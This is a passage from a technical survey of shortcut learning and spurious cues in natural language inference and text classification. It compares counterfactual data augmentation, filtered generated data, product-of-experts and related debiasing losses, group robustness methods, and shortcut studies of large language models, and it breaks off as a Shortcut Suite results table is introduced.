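In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) created counterfactually augmented data by asking crowd workers to edit each text so that a different label became correct, without making unnecessary changes. In one film review, a worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and the rating from three stars to eight. Anything the worker leaves unchanged, such as the film's genre, then appears with both labels and predicts neither, so nobody has to name the misleading cue beforehand.

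A linear classifier trained on 1,707 ordinary reviews scored 80% on ordinary test reviews and 51% on edited ones. With the edited training reviews added, it scored 84% on ordinary reviews and 87% on edited ones, and words such as "romantic" and "horror" no longer predicted sentiment. On Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, BERT trained on an equal mix of ordinary and edited film reviews scored 4 to 5 points higher than BERT trained on the same number of reviews, all ordinary.

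For NLI, workers produced four new versions of each SNLI pair, two with an edited hypothesis and two with an edited premise. Three of the resulting five pairs share a hypothesis but have different labels, so that hypothesis no longer predicts the label. A network given only hypotheses scored 60.2% on SNLI after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, but 44.0% after training on 8,300 original and edited pairs combined. The table gives BERT's accuracy, in percent, when given both sentences.

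| Training pairs | Ordinary SNLI | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 ordinary | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 8,300 original and edited | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| About 500,000 ordinary | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

Training BERT on about 6,700 edited pairs did more for its accuracy on edited premises than training it on half a million ordinary pairs. However, the edited training and test pairs came from the same procedure, so BERT may have learned the workers' editing habits. Collecting three hundred times as many edited pairs would also be expensive.

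A different dataset gives a better test. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on the same 8,300 original and edited pairs and found that it did no better on MNLI than RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. The edited data was less varied, with about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200. On the stress test that adds "and false is not true", training on the edited data gave worse results than training on the 1,700 original pairs alone.

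### Why the edits can backfire

An example from the talk by He shows how an edit can hide useful information. Suppose the training data contains "The book is good" (positive) and "The movie is boring" (negative), and editors add "The book is not good" and "The movie is fascinating". The words "book" and "movie" now occur with both labels, as intended, but so does "good". A classifier that weighs each word separately would learn to ignore "good".

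Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, prove that if editors change every feature that determines the label, training a linear model on the edited data yields one that ignores the cue. If they change only some of these features, the unchanged features look as irrelevant as the cue, and the model can do worse than one trained without edits.

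They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 SNLI pairs and 700 edits of a single type. Training on inserted words gave 79.3% accuracy on test pairs edited the same way, compared with 74.9% from training on 1,400 unedited pairs. But on test pairs where the edit added or removed a negation, accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 69.3% from training on the unedited pairs. In a dataset of yes/no questions, however, training on replaced words also helped with questions where the edit changed a quantity.

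The variety of edits mattered more than the number of examples. With the training set fixed at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI rose as the edits covered more types. When Joshi and He added more edited data, its advantage over ordinary SNLI data disappeared at about 2,000 examples, probably because workers kept making the same kinds of edit.

The talk by He reports that the edits also strengthened two known cues. Among hypotheses with a negation word, the share of contradictions rose from 0.52 in the original pairs to 0.66 in the augmented data. Among pairs where the premise contains more than 90% of the hypothesis's words, the share of entailments rose from 0.66 to 0.77. Adding "not" is a quick way to turn a pair with another label into a contradiction, so the instruction to change little may have encouraged the habit that created the negation cue.

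Models trained on the augmented data scored 49.6% on the negation stress test, while models trained on the same amount of ordinary data scored 57.5%. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, the scores were 55.7% and 63.3%. We would expect these drops if the correlation drives the errors, but the edited data was also less varied, which may also have lowered the scores. The low hypothesis-only scores had not revealed the problem, perhaps because relatively few hypotheses contain a negation.

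Looser edits may avoid some of these problems. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite reviews more freely. Training on the rewritten reviews improved sentiment classification on both familiar and new kinds of text, and in some settings worked better than training on human edits.

### Generating pairs and filtering out cues

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, fine-tuned GPT-2 to write new NLI pairs, then filtered them with the z statistic that Gardner and colleagues had used to find artifacts. The filter builds a dataset in batches. After each batch, it measures how strongly each feature is linked to each label, then rejects any new pair that has one of the features most strongly linked to its label. The features are single words, word pairs,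 hypothesis length, word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only BERT.

Adding generated data without the filter would have made things worse, because the generator had learned SNLI's cues so well that the filter rejected about 85% of its output. Wu and colleagues therefore trained the generator further to avoid the words and phrases that led to rejection.

One version of the training data kept all the original pairs and added filtered ones, while the other filtered the originals too. For MNLI, each version had about 744,000 pairs, nearly twice as many as the original data. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The hard subset contains pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier got wrong.

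| Training data | MNLI | Hard subset of MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MNLI | 83.9 | 76.4 | 54.4 |
| Original plus filtered new pairs | 84.7 | 79.0 | 62.6 |
| Filtered original plus filtered new pairs | 82.6 | 78.9 | 67.7 |

Filtering the originals as well raised the HANS score by another 5 points, although HANS scores varied by several points between runs. It also lowered accuracy on the ordinary test by 2 points, a trade-off that makes sense if cues help models on that test.

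The filter may not account for all of the gains over the original data. Wu and colleagues had also used RoBERTa-large to check the generated pairs, keeping only those whose labels it predicted with high confidence. BERT may therefore have benefited from a stronger model's predictions and from having more data. The gains were smaller for stronger models. Adding filtered pairs to the original data raised RoBERTa-large's HANS score by 3 points, compared with 8 for BERT.

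### Premises rewritten by a language model

Román Jaimes used newer language models to automate counterfactual editing. He ranked two-word phrases in SNLI by PMI multiplied by the logarithm of their count, which favours phrases like "nobody is" over common ones like "in the". He took 14,631 training pairs containing the top phrases and used GPT-5-mini to rewrite each premise so that the label changed. For example, rewriting a premise about two boys on a trampoline to place them indoors turned "The boys are outside" from an entailment into a contradiction. He kept only the rewrites that passed checks by both GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

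Each rewrite changes the premise and the label but keeps the hypothesis, so the wording of the hypothesis cannot predict which label is correct. The test set has 468 original pairs and 468 rewritten ones. Half of the pairs with "nobody is" in the hypothesis are now contradictions, whereas all of them were before. A model counts as consistent on an original and its rewrite only if it labels both correctly. A model that sees only the hypothesis gives both the same label, so its consistency is always 0%.

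ELECTRA-Small, already trained on SNLI, was then trained further on the original and rewritten pairs, either alone or mixed with an equal number of random SNLI pairs. The random pairs were redrawn for each pass over the data, which was meant to keep the model from forgetting the ordinary task.

| Further training | Ordinary SNLI | New test set | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
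| Original and rewritten pairs | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| The same, mixed with random SNLI pairs | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

Mixing in ordinary data preserved nearly all of the original accuracy without reducing consistency. But the new test set comes from the same procedure as the new training data, and Román Jaimes did not test the model on HANS or MNLI. The rewriting also never produces neutral pairs, so they make up a sixth of the new data instead of a third. A model could improve on the new test just by predicting neutral less often, which would also lower its accuracy on ordinary SNLI.

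The labels may follow a different convention too. The checking models had instructions to treat anything the premise leaves out as absent from the scene. Under that rule, some pairs that SNLI's workers might have called neutral become contradictions, so part of the gain could come from learning the rule.

### How far should balancing go?

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that no amount of balancing can solve the problem. In their first four training examples, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs equally often with both labels, so this is a competency problem as Gardner and colleagues define it. Yet a model can memorise that "very good" is positive and then mislabel "not very good".

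Balancing word pairs as well would remove that shortcut, but longer phrases can mislead a model in the same way. If the longest text has n words and every combination of up to n words is balanced, nothing in a text predicts its label, so a model has nothing to learn. Even balancing pairs can remove too much, since in an XOR task the label depends entirely on the pair of features. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing would remove every misleading cue and keep enough signal.

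They also doubt that such a balance would be desirable. People usually leave most context unsaid, so a reader needs default assumptions, for instance that someone who receives a gift is happy. Such an assumption is sometimes wrong, but a model that never learned it would understand less. They would rather add examples of negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and let models abstain when a text is ambiguous.

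The argument against balancing every feature is sound, but it has little bearing on balancing a few chosen ones. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that partial balancing can improve generalisation, and Wu and colleagues' results support this, though scores on ordinary tests fell by about 2 points. A model can also learn from its pretraining text that people like gifts, so removing that link from a small labelled dataset need not remove the knowledge from the model.

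The talk by He suggests that how well balancing the data works depends on whether the cue can affect the correct label. Balancing works for a cue that cannot, such as a film's title. The RoBERTa experiment by Joshi and colleagues showed that it is not enough for negation or word overlap, which can affect the label. For such cues, He recommends more diverse data and better pretraining.

Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, such as links between gender and profession. They want models to lose these default assumptions, though by their own argument balancing the data can only partly achieve this.

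## Retraining with a changed objective

Researchers can also leave the training data as it is and change the loss, so that using the cue reduces the loss less. This avoids the need for new examples, but many of the methods require someone to describe the cue or to label the examples where the cue points to the wrong label.

### Product of experts

He and colleagues proposed one such method at about the same time as Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. The researchers first train a bias-only model, a classifier that sees only the cue, such as the hypothesis or the share of words that the two sentences have in common. They then freeze this model and train the main model on the full input, but compute the loss from a combined prediction:

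p̂(y) = softmax(log p_main(y) + log p_bias(y))

Adding the two models' log-probabilities amounts to multiplying their probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to 1, so the method is called product of experts. At test time, the researchers use the main model without the bias-only model.

The factorisation of the training data into a cue b and content g shows why this can work. If b and g are independent given the label, p(y | x) is proportional to p(g | y) p(y | b). Dividing by the bias-only model's share leaves

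p(y | x) / p(y | b) ∝ p(g | y)

A correlation shift changes p(y | b) but not p(g | y). If the combined prediction reaches p(y | x) and the bias-only model has learned p(y | b), the main model's prediction is proportional to p(g | y), which stays the same in the test data. When all labels are equally common, the main model therefore predicts the probability of each label given the content alone, p(y | g).

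In the earlier example, the content predicts the label correctly 80% of the time and the cue 90%. The best predictor for the training data scores 10% once the link between cue and label reverses. A main model trained in a product with the bias-only model would score 80%, because the bias-only model already supplies all the log-odds that come from the cue.

He and colleagues describe the same procedure as residual fitting, because the main model learns what the bias-only model leaves unexplained. They show that the new objective equals the ordinary log-likelihood plus an extra term for each example, −log Σₖ p_bias(k) p_main(k). The sum is large when both models assign high probability to the same label, so training discourages the main model from repeating a confident bias-only prediction.

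### One training step

*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) gives the gradient for the product of experts. As in ordinary training, each example pushes up the score of its correct label by 1 minus that label's probability, but the probability comes from the combined prediction.

Suppose a hypothesis contains "not", and the bias-only model gives contradiction a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each. The main model has learned nothing yet and gives every label one third, so the combined prediction is the same as the bias-only model's.

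| Correct label | Push on its score, ordinary training | Push on its score, product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Entailment | 0.67 | 0.95 |

The main model therefore learns little from a pair that the cue already explains and a lot from one where the cue misleads. Over many pairs with the cue, the changes to the contradiction score cancel out. If contradiction is correct in 90% of them, its score rises by 0.10 in those and falls by 0.90 in the rest, so the average change is 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.90 = 0. In ordinary training, the average change is 0.9 × 0.67 − 0.1 × 0.33 = 0.57, so the model picks up the cue.

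The pushes cancel only if the bias-only model's confidence matches its accuracy. If that model gave contradiction a probability of 0.99, the sum would be −0.09, and the main model would learn to avoid predicting contradiction whenever the input contained "not". If it gave contradiction a probability of 0.70, the sum would be 0.20, and the main model would still learn part of the cue.

### When the cue and the content are not independent

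Clark and colleagues built a version of MNLI that breaks the independence assumption by adding one token to the front of each hypothesis and another to the end. In 80% of the training pairs, the front token matched the label nine times out of ten and the end token was "0". In the other 20%, the front token was random and the end token was "1". The bias-only model saw only the front token, so it had no way to lower its confidence on the pairs where that token was random.

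The main model had access to the end token and learned to cancel out the bias-only prediction whenever the front token was random. That prediction was absent at test time, so the main model overcorrected. On pairs ending in "1", it gave the label named by the front token an average probability of 22.5%, while an unbiased model would have given about 33%.

To prevent this, Clark and colleagues multiply log p_bias by a nonnegative weight g(x) that the network computes for each example. They call this version learned-mixin. The network set the weight to 0.00 when the front token was random and to about 1.9 otherwise. On test data with random front tokens, accuracy was 63.2% after ordinary training, 71.9% with the plain product and 75.8% with learned-mixin. A model trained on random tokens from the start scored 78.9%.

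With learned-mixin, the network can set the weight on the bias-only prediction close to zero everywhere and still learn the cue, which happened on a question-answering dataset. Clark and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the weighted bias-only prediction from becoming uniform, but researchers must choose its strength.

Natural cues such as "not" also violate the assumption. They are part of a sentence's meaning, so a bias-only model that sees them learns some of what the main model needs. The more of this valid information the bias-only model captures, the more useful training signal the method removes from the main model.

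### Gains on HANS and costs on MNLI

He and colleagues compared three bias-only models. One was a BERT given only the hypothesis. Another added up the word vectors of each sentence, ignoring word order. The third used hand-built features such as word overlap, negation and difference in length. The main model was also a BERT. The table shows its accuracy on MNLI and its F1 for the non-entailed label in each part of HANS.

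| Bias-only model | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 84.5 | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| Hypothesis only | 84.3 | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
| Summed word vectors | 82.1 | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 |
| Hand-built features | 81.7 | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |

The gains were large, and MNLI scores fell by 0.2 to 2.8 points. Weaker networks lost far more. When the bias-only model used summed word vectors, Decomposable Attention fell from 72.2% to 56.3% on MNLI. Both models ignore word order, so Decomposable Attention could learn little that the bias-only model had not already captured.

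Removing a cue does not easily explain the highest HANS score in the table, 79.8. A model that sees only the hypothesis cannot detect word overlap, yet using such a model raised the lexical overlap score more than using the hand-built features did. He and colleagues also trained BERT for eight passes over the data with the new objective but only four without it, and longer training may help a network learn from rare counterexamples. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues did not find the same benefit. BERT's HANS accuracy was 60.4% when they debiased it against hypothesis cues only and 61.9% after ordinary training.

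Deleting the examples that a bias-only model gets right works much worse than reducing their influence. When He and colleagues deleted the examples that a model using the hand-built features got right, BERT's MNLI accuracy fell to 51.7%. BERT had learned to treat word overlap as a sign of non-entailment, so on the lexical overlap part of HANS its F1 was 66.0 for non-entailed pairs but only 10.0 for entailed ones.

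A gentler alternative is to multiply each example's loss by 1 − p_bias(correct label). In Clark and colleagues' experiments, this reweighting raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 62.4% to 69.2%, slightly more than the product of experts (67.9%), and lowered MNLI accuracy less. But it needs a bias-only model that does clearly better on some examples than on others. Clark and colleagues also planted a token that usually ruled out one of the three labels without favoring either of the others. The bias-only model then gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every pair, so the weights were nearly equal. Reweighting raised accuracy by only 2 points, compared with 9 for the product of experts.

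Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues generalised reweighting by raising the factor to a power γ, normally 2, and called the result debiased focal loss. It raised BERT's HANS accuracy to 69.3%, compared with 66.3% for their product of experts. They also combined two bias-only models, one for hypothesis cues and one for overlap. This improved BERT on both HANS and the MNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, by nearly as much as targeting each cue separately. Debiasing can therefore cover several cues at once, but researchers have to specify those cues.

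### Confidence regularisation

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, found that the product of experts loses accuracy on MNLI largely on pairs the bias-only model gets right. On such a pair, the main model can be wrong without much penalty. If it gives the correct label, contradiction, a probability of 0.20 and the other labels 0.40 each, and the bias-only model gives contradiction 0.90, the combined prediction still gives contradiction 0.82. Putting the bias-only model back at test time restored the accuracy on MNLI but brought back the failure on HANS.

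Their alternative, confidence regularisation, keeps the correct answer as the target and lowers only the confidence. It starts with a teacher, a copy of the network trained in the ordinary way. For each example, β is the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label. The teacher's probabilities p then become

p′ⱼ = pⱼ^(1−β) / Σₖ pₖ^(1−β)

and the main model learns to reproduce p′. Suppose the teacher gives contradiction 0.96 and the other labels 0.02 each. With β = 0.9, the targets become 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29, so contradiction is still the most probable label. With β = 0.05, contradiction keeps a target of 0.95.

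Averaged over five runs, BERT's HANS accuracy rose from 61.1% to 69.1%, while its accuracy on the MNLI development set stayed at 84.3%. The product of experts did equally well on HANS (69.2%), but its MNLI test accuracy fell by 1.6 points. Part of the gain is unrelated to the cue, since HANS accuracy still rose to 64.4% when Utama and colleagues trained on the teacher's unscaled probabilities.

Paraphrase detection shows how much the approach depends on the data. The table gives the percent accuracy of BERT when trained on Quora questions and tested on PAWS, where the two questions in each pair share nearly all their words.

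| Training | Paraphrases | Non-paraphrases | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.9 | 9.8 | 53.4 |
| Product of experts | 71.0 | 49.9 | 60.5 |
| Confidence regularisation | 91.0 | 19.8 | 55.4 |

Guessing would average 50%. Confidence regularisation avoided most of the damage on paraphrases by changing the model very little. The product of experts changed it a lot, but mainly by making it less likely to label any pair a paraphrase. The bias-only model is right with more than 80% confidence on 53% of the Quora pairs, compared with 12% of the MNLI pairs. For many Quora pairs, the scaled targets are therefore almost uniform, and the main model learns little from them.

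### Cues that nobody has named

All these methods need a bias-only model, and building one normally requires knowing the cue. *Learning from others' mistakes* instead uses a weak learner, a network too small to learn much more than surface cues. This weak learner, a version of BERT with 4 million parameters fine-tuned on MNLI in the ordinary way, scored 67% on MNLI and 0.4% on the non-entailed HANS pairs.

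In 43% of the 1,000 training pairs that the small network got wrong with the most confidence, it had predicted contradiction for a hypothesis with a negation word. In another 43%, it had predicted entailment for a pair with high word overlap. The network had thus learned the two best-known NLI cues, although nobody had specified them. Using it as the bias-only model in a product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs from 26.7% to 56.4%, but lowered accuracy from 98.1% to 81.1% on entailed HANS pairs and from 84.5% to 81.4% on MNLI. Adding some of the ordinary loss recovered 2 points on MNLI but reduced accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs to 41.4%.

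Training can also fail when the weak learner is too strong. When the weak learner had 41 million parameters, the main model scored 97% on non-entailed HANS pairs, 3% on entailed ones and 28% on MNLI, which is below chance. A weak learner of this size solved most training pairs correctly and confidently, by legitimate means as well as by surface cues. The main model then learned mostly from the pairs the weak learner got wrong, and predicted the opposite of what the weak learner would.

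Another way to get a model that relies on cues is to stop training before it learns anything else. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, added a token representing a label to MNLI pairs and tracked BERT during training. Early on, BERT scored 100% on test pairs where the token matched the correct label and almost 0% where it did not. They therefore trained a copy of BERT on only 2,000 MNLI pairs, for three passes, and used its predictions on the other training pairs in place of those from a bias-only model.

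With the briefly trained model, the product of experts raised HANS accuracy from 61.5% to 68.5%, about the same as the 67.9% reached with a hand-built model of the overlap cue. But MNLI accuracy fell to 80.7%, 2.2 points lower than with the hand-built model, probably because the briefly trained model marks more examples as biased. Utama and colleagues recovered 1.2 of those points by gradually flattening its predictions during training, though this lowered HANS accuracy by 1.7 points. When they flattened the predictions completely in an experiment on paraphrases, BERT returned to its original behaviour, so even late in training it could still pick up a cue that the objective no longer discouraged.

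Debiasing without naming the cue in advance may help on other data. With confidence regularisation, debiasing against word overlap raised accuracy on two of four other NLI datasets and lowered it on the other two. Using the briefly trained model instead raised accuracy on all four, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. The differences are small, but we would expect them if a method aimed at a single cue leaves the model free to rely on others.

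Just Train Twice, an even simpler method, trains a model in the ordinary way, then trains again with more weight on the examples the first model got wrong. In *UNMASK*'s comparison, this raised BERT's HANS accuracy by 5.8 points but lowered RoBERTa's by 2.0, and BERT lost nearly 5 points on SNLI. *UNMASK* did not test the method on toxic comments because BERT misclassified only about 3% of the training examples, too few for the second round. A well-trained model's errors may also include mislabelled and ambiguous examples, and giving those more weight does not teach the task.

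### Training for the worst group

If every training example has a label for the cue as well as for the task, developers can divide the data into groups, such as contradictions with and without a negation word. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) then minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over models of max over groups g of R_g

Here R_g is the average loss in group g. The two hypothetical models described earlier show how this objective differs from ordinary training. One partly relies on a cue and scores 98% on aligned pairs and 60% on conflicting ones, while the other ignores the cue and scores 85% on both. When 90% of pairs are aligned, the average error is 5.8% for the partly reliant model and 15% for the other, so the partly reliant model is better under an objective based on the average. But its error in the worst group is 40%, compared with 15%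 for the model that ignores the cue, so the latter is better under group DRO.

Group DRO is limited in practice because a large network can memorise the few conflicting examples, which brings the training loss in every group close to zero. The highest group loss then no longer distinguishes a model that has learned to interpret those examples from one that has memorised them, so developers have to constrain the network in some other way, for instance by stopping training early.

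Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting, is based on the idea that an ordinary network may have learned the content but given it too little weight. Developers freeze everything except the final layer and refit that layer on data with groups of equal size. This takes little compute, since it only requires a logistic regression on the frozen layers' output vectors. It can help only if those vectors already contain the right information in a form that a linear rule can use.

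### A comparison on two tasks

*UNMASK* (2026) compared several of these methods on BERT and RoBERTa, with three training runs each. It built the bias-only models and most of the groups from cues it had verified automatically, so nobody had to label identities or sentence types by hand. The table shows percent accuracy on all of HANS and on the worst group of CivilComments.

| Method | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | CivilComments, BERT | CivilComments, RoBERTa |
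|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.4 | 74.5 | 59.0 | 55.7 |
| Product of experts | 63.8 | 78.0 | 66.0 | 64.9 |
| Product of experts with group weights | 65.0 | 78.6 | 64.7 | 61.8 |
| Last-layer retraining | no gain | no gain | 71.8 | 72.1 |
| Retraining all layers on balanced groups | 56.8 | 76.7 | 67.0 | 71.8 |
| Erasing cue directions | 57.3 | 71.6 | 65.4 | 64.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 58.2 | 72.5 | not run | not run |

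A product of experts that also gives more weight to rare combinations of cue and label produced the largest gains on HANS, 12.6 points for BERT and 4.1 for RoBERTa. But BERT's gain started from a low baseline. Its final score of 65.0%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points across the three runs, is only 2.6 points above the 62.4% that Clark and colleagues got from BERT with ordinary training. With the product of experts, BERT still got only 19% of the non-entailed subsequence pairs right, and RoBERTa 40%.

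Last-layer retraining was the best method on CivilComments but did not help on NLI. On MNLI, it lowered BERT's overall accuracy by 3.4 points and its accuracy on neutral pairs with a negation word from 62% to 38%, although there are only 87 such pairs. *UNMASK* suggests that identity mentions mostly affect one label, toxic, which the frozen network already separates well. The NLI cues are spread over three labels and depend on sentence structure, and a new final layer cannot add a distinction that the frozen network doesn't make.

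Some of the improvement on CivilComments probably comes from balancing toxic and non-toxic comments, which had already helped DistilBERT in experiments by Koh and colleagues. *UNMASK* partly controls for this by repeating last-layer retraining with groups based on the ten words most strongly linked to a label, all of them insults. These groups also balance the two labels, but worst-group accuracy reached only 64.8%, or 68.2% when the words first had to pass the same statistical tests as the other cues. The choice of cue therefore seems to matter too.

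With the product of experts, however, insult cues gave the better result, 69.3% compared with 66.0% for identity cues. The version that used identity cues wrongly flagged fewer non-toxic comments about all eight identities but missed more toxic ones. A developer cannot tell from a worst-group score which of these errors is worse.

Erasing the cue from the network's internal representation with LEACE harmed performance most. LEACE finds the directions from which a linear classifier could read the cue and projects them out. BERT lost about 15 points on MNLI and 17 on SNLI. RoBERTa's accuracy improved greatly on non-entailed HANS pairs but fell to 59% on entailed pairs. This fits He and colleagues' view that deleting a cue also removes information the task requires. On film reviews, where the "cues" were words such as "terrible" and "superb", erasing them lowered BERT's accuracy from 92% to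 72%.

### What remains inside a debiased model

A model can score better on a challenge set and still represent the cue. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) trained classifiers, called probes, to read known cues from a model's internal representation. They measured how easily the probes could do this, using the same kind of description-length measure as Lovering and colleagues. The cues were easier to read from debiased models than from ordinary ones, and the more strongly the training pushed a model away from a cue, the easier the cue was to read.

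To compensate for a bias-only model, the main model has to predict that model's output, which requires detecting the cue. In the two-token experiment, the main model did this when it learned to subtract the bias-only prediction. A probe can show that information about the cue is present, but not that the final layer uses it. For example, a model that handles "not" correctly must still represent the word somewhere.

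*UNMASK* used its cue-removing edits to measure how much debiased versions of BERT still relied on surface cues. Last-layer retraining reduced the edits' average effect by 62% and product of experts reduced it by 52%, with large differences between runs. Both methods left a substantial part of the reliance on cues in place.

Retained cues matter in practice if developers later fine-tune a debiased model on new data. If a cue is easy to read from the model's representation, the model can readily learn to rely on it, and nothing in the new objective would discourage this.

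### Tuning on the test set

Most of these methods have a setting that controls how strongly they discourage the cue. It is hard to choose this setting using data that resembles the training data, because accuracy on such data usually falls as the debiasing gets stronger. HANS and similar test sets have no separate development data, so some researchers have chosen the setting using the test set. Clark and colleagues did this for the penalty in learned-mixin and call it an important caveat.

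Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found that debiased focal loss scored 69.3% on HANS with the default γ of 2. When they tried five values of γ and kept the one that did best on HANS, the score rose to 72.0%, while MNLI accuracy fell from 84.0% to 82.8%. Tuning therefore added 2.7 points, more than a third of the gain they had achieved without it.

Knowledge of the test set can also enter through the bias-only model. Clark and colleagues worked on a question-answering test in which every passage contains a distracting sentence that resembles the question. One of their bias-only models looked for sentences that share words with the question, and another did the same but ignored pronouns and numbers, because the distracting sentences never share those with the question. With learned-mixin and its penalty, using the first model raised F1 from 42.5 to 48.3, and using the second, which was fitted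 to the test, raised it to 51.8. The bias-only models for HANS have a similar advantage, since their features include whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, one of the three heuristics HANS tests.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on ten datasets with different cues, where debiasing raised accuracy by 0.2 to 3.8 points. But they chose the strength of the debiasing separately for nearly every dataset, using labelled development examples from it. A developer without labelled examples from the new source could not do this.

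Utama and colleagues avoided the problem in their work on unknown cues. They used only the training data to choose the number of examples and passes for the briefly trained model, requiring 60% to 70% accuracy on unseen training examples and more than 90% confidence in most predictions. They also kept the same flattening schedule for all three tasks. HANS accuracy still rose by 5 to 8 points, a better guide to what a developer could expect than the gains tuned on HANS.

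## Large language models under prompting and fine-tuning

A large language model can classify text without training on a labelled dataset for that task. A user describes the task in a prompt, sometimes with a few worked examples, and the model writes the label. The model's parameters do not change, so any link it uses between a surface cue and a label must come from the examples in the prompt or from earlier training.

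### Where the link comes from

A survey by Song, Li and colleagues (2024), *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, separates "acquired" shortcuts, which a model picks up from examples in the prompt, from "instinctive" ones, which it already has. Instinctive shortcuts can come from pretraining text or from instruction tuning, in which developers later train the model on many tasks phrased as instructions. For example, a model may answer that Bill Gates is the founder of Microsoft when the text says only that he visited one of its buildings.

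What counts as a correlation shift depends on where the model learned the correlation. For a fine-tuned model, as for BERT, the shift is between the fine-tuning set and the test data. When a model learns from examples in the prompt, those examples replace the training set, and there are so few of them that strong correlations can arise by chance. A cue with two equally common values that is unrelated to a two-way label will still match the label in all four examples of a four-example prompt one time in 16. Among 100 such cues, about six would look like perfect predictors.

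Pretraining text has no task labels, so researchers cannot calculate p(y | b) for it directly and instead use stand-ins, such as how often two names appear in the same article. Instruction tuning adds a further difficulty because its data can include the datasets whose cues the earlier studies measured. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, note that the instruction data of OLMo 2, an open language model, includes a version of SNLI with explanations. Models may therefore have learned the writing habits of SNLI's crowd workers even if nobody fine-tuned them on NLI alone.

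### Links from earlier training

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) planted a link between surnames and personal attributes in pretraining text. They generated profiles of 20,000 fictional people, with attributes such as birth city and employer. A person's surname determined the attribute with probability ρ, which is much like the cheating rate that He and colleagues used on SNLI. Otherwise, the attribute was random. The researchers pretrained networks of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on texts describing half of these people, then fine-tuned them to answer questions about people in the texts and to reply "I don't know" about anyone else.

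As ρ rose, the networks recalled fewer facts about the people in their training data and were less likely to respond that the answer was unknown when asked about anyone else. Larger networks did no better. If the profiles of the unseen people follow the same rule, a guess based on the surname is usually right when ρ is high, so the fault is partly that the network presents the guess as a known fact.

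The same study put short factual questions to GPT-5 and three open models, ten times each. As a stand-in for ρ, it measured how often the names in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. The models were more confident and gave the same answer more often when the names appeared together more often. For the two smaller models, most methods of detecting wrong answers did little better than chance in the group with the most overlap. However, names that appear together are often linked by a true fact, so confidence in such answers is partly justified. The study did not measure accuracy after a link had changed.

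Changing a single word in the input shows more directly what a model relies on. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked LLaMA 3.1 8B whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. They ran every summary twice, changing only the patient's gender in the prompt. Gender should not matter, because the clinical evidence in the summary determines the correct answer, but the model's answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease. The model had no examples or fine-tuning for this task, so it must have learned the association in earlier training.

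Sakib and colleagues then tried to correct such errors without retraining. Their method measures the model's preference between "yes" and "no" at each layer. If an early layer and the last layer agree and the preference has grown by more than a set amount, the method pushes the answer further in that direction. If they agree on "yes" but the preference has grown little, it pushes the answer towards "no". Otherwise, it leaves the answer unchanged.

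This corrected 17.7% of the errors and made 1.3% of the correct answers wrong. For hypertension, the share of answers that changed with gender fell from 53.5% to 38.0%, so much of the reliance on gender remained. Asking the model to reason step by step corrected 35.7% of the errors but made 47.5% of the correct answers wrong, perhaps partly because replies without a usable answer counted as wrong.

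### Shortcut Suite

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight language models from 2023 in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, using a collection of test sets called Shortcut Suite. It includes 3,000 ordinary MNLI pairs, balanced across the three labels, and 3,000 pairs from each part of HANS. Three more sets alter the MNLI pairs. The first adds a phrase such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis, as in the earlier stress tests. The second repeats a phrase such as "red is red" five times at the start or end of a sentence. The third rewrites the premise in the style of the Bible.

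The researchers asked the models for an answer alone or for step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer, with and without three worked examples. The table gives percent accuracy for the prompts without examples. The last two columns cover the HANS pairs in which the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise.

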